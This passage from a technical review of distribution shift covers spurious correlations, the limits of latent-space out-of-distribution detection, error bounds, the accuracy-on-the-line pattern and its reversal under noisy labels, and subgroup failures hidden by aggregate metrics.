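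Larger models have the same weakness. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed sounds such as coughing with unrelated background noise 8 decibels quieter. A classifier saw one or five labelled clips per class, then had to recognise the same sounds against different backgrounds. Many methods that had similar accuracy when the backgrounds matched did much worse when they changed, and the size of the drop varied widely between methods. Accuracy also dropped when large pretrained audio models were used as frozen encoders, so limited encoder size cannot be the explanation. A classifier head fitted to five clips per class has little basis for telling the sound from its background.

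More varied training examples can reduce the problem but cause more errors elsewhere. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, with 11 and 7 billion parameters. As the share of training examples with misleading cues rose, accuracy improved on types of cue the models had not seen but fell on ordinary images. The models may have learned to rely less on cues that are usually right.

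### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar latents

If errors came only from latents far from the training latents, a system could flag unusual latents and decline to predict, as many OOD detectors do. A common detector fits a normal distribution to the latents of each class and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, which gives more weight to directions in which the training latents vary little.

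Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Distance in latent space separated the dogs from images of the training classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The latents of dogs overlapped with those of cats because the training task did not require the network to tell them apart.

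The model has no dog class, so every prediction for a dog is wrong. W1 between the cat and dog latents can be close to zero and R_S can be small, while the latent concept shift is 1 because the same latents are labeled "cat" in the source and "dog" in the target. This failure has the same form as the formal counterexamples to alignment, but it arose from ordinary training without any alignment penalty. The hydrogen compounds inside the training region may be a milder case, with an R² of 0.8 compared with 0.998 for ordinary test data.

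A better distance may not solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on familiar and unfamiliar latents from four ImageNet models, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples in advance. Even this classifier could not completely separate the two groups on the harder datasets. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses the latents, but the test shows only what a linear classifier can achieve.

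When the latents do differ, irrelevant directions can hide the difference. Keeping only the directions most useful for a given unfamiliar dataset raised the Mahalanobis method's AUC by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing the shift. Badea and colleagues found that X-ray latents could also move without affecting the diagnosis, which means a latent distance can flag harmless shifts as well as miss harmful ones.

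### Accuracy on the line

The bounds also fail to predict accuracy-on-the-line, the pattern behind the agreement method. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) credit Miller and colleagues (2021) with first demonstrating this pattern across many datasets. Researchers test for it by plotting many models by their source and target accuracies, fitting a line, and checking its R² (*Data Curation Matters*, 2025).

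A bound permits much more variation. Let D be the sum of the shift terms. Exchanging the roles of S and T in the derivation shows that R_T is also at least R_S − D, so the bound confines models to a band:

R_S − D ≤ R_T ≤ R_S + D.

With D = 0.3, the bound allows a target error of 0 to 35% for a model with 5% source error, and 0 to 40% for a model with 10% source error. These ranges overlap, so the bound does not guarantee that the model with the lower source error will also have the lower target error.

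Because the band must cover the worst case, it can show that a failure was possible, and an error outside it proves that some assumption was false. It does not determine the slope of the line or how often bad cases occur among the models and datasets people use.

An average-case explanation is based on the difficulty of individual examples. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives each image a confusion score based on a model's class probabilities. Shifted datasets had higher average scores, and their larger share of confusing images was a major source of the fall in accuracy.

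A small calculation shows how this could produce a line. Suppose that 10% of source examples and 40% of target examples are hard, and that a model errs on 2% of easy examples and 40% of hard ones in both domains. Its source error is 5.8% and its target error is 17.2%. A better model that halves both error rates has a source error of 2.9% and a target error of 8.6%. Both models lie on a line with a slope of about 3. The largest density ratio κ is 4, so the density-ratio bound on the weaker model's target error is 23.2%. The line depends on the models improving on easy and hard examples in the same proportion, which is not part of the bound.

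In some of the comparisons already described, higher source accuracy did not go with better results on shifted data. Full fine-tuning had higher source accuracy than linear probing but lower accuracy on most shifted data. In the materials tests, better source accuracy usually went with better results on missing elements, but for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen the random forest ranked first or second despite its poor source accuracy.

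### How noisy labels reverse the line

Sanyal and colleagues identified a combination of conditions that makes the slope of target accuracy against source accuracy negative. They trained networks on coloured digits until the networks fitted every training label, including deliberately wrong ones. The target data had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks with higher source accuracy had higher target accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower target accuracy when many were.

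The same reversal appeared across more than 400 models trained on satellite images in which the region correlated with the label and labels were corrupted with probability 0.5. The correlation between the two accuracies was positive without corrupted labels, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. The spurious correlation alone was therefore not enough to cause the reversal, and further tests indicated that noise alone was not enough either.

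Their theorem explains the target errors with a linear classifier. Some input coordinates carry the signal, and the others are nuisance coordinates, which are irrelevant to the label. The shift moves only the nuisance coordinates. Suppose the classifier gives K of them weights between τ and M in size, and the shift pushes the score down by at least γ per unit of total weight on average. Let σ be the scale of the random part of the shift and C the largest positive score before it. If C is at most τγK, an input with a positive score becomes negative with probability at least

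1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = K · (τγ − C/K)² / (2σ²M²).

With τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and σ = C = 1, this probability is at least 12% for K = 25, at least 71% for K = 40 and more than 99.9% for K = 100. The small downward pushes add up in proportion to K, but their random parts partly cancel, so the sum of those parts grows only as √K.

The Wasserstein bound captures this mechanism. If each of the K coordinates moves by 0.5 on average, this alone makes W1 at least 0.5√K, and the classifier's Lipschitz constant on these coordinates is 0.1√K. Their product, 0.05K, equals the average fall in the score and exceeds the maximum score of 1 when K is greater than 20. But someone who looks only at source accuracy would not notice K growing.

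Memorising wrong labels makes K grow, because the classifier has to use nuisance coordinates to tell a mislabelled example from its neighbours. A larger dataset with the same noise rate contains more mislabelled examples. In the simulations, more data always raised source accuracy, but with noisy labels it lowered target accuracy. This resembles the curve for hydrogen compounds, although nobody has shown that the materials models fail for the same reason.

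### Whether the line is an artefact of the benchmarks

A close linear fit between source and target accuracy across a whole dataset can also hide subgroups in which the relation is reversed. If each additional point of source accuracy raises accuracy by one point on 80% of the target examples and lowers it by one point on the other 20%, the overall slope is still 0.6.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such subgroups. According to an MIT IMES article, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers trained thousands of models and looked for target examples that the models with the best source accuracy got wrong. They separated out the examples that models misclassified most, to avoid confusing difficult examples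 with spurious correlations. In widely used benchmarks, the method found subgroups where target accuracy did not rise with source accuracy. Such a search can pick out examples by chance, but Salaudeen and colleagues report that the subgroups were semantically coherent, which makes chance less likely.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful shift in a spurious correlation, so ordinary training does well on them because the shortcuts it learned still work. Salaudeen et al. show in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that benchmarks in which non-causal correlations reverse do not have a strong positive linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

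Results from *ODP-Bench* fit this account. Its methods for predicting target accuracy failed on subgroups with strong spurious correlations. Yu and colleagues then tested five of these methods on the individual categories of PACS, an image collection whose domains differ in artistic style. These categories are also subgroups, but they have no strong spurious correlation. The average rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.79. For agreement between models, the method most closely tied to the line, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.92.
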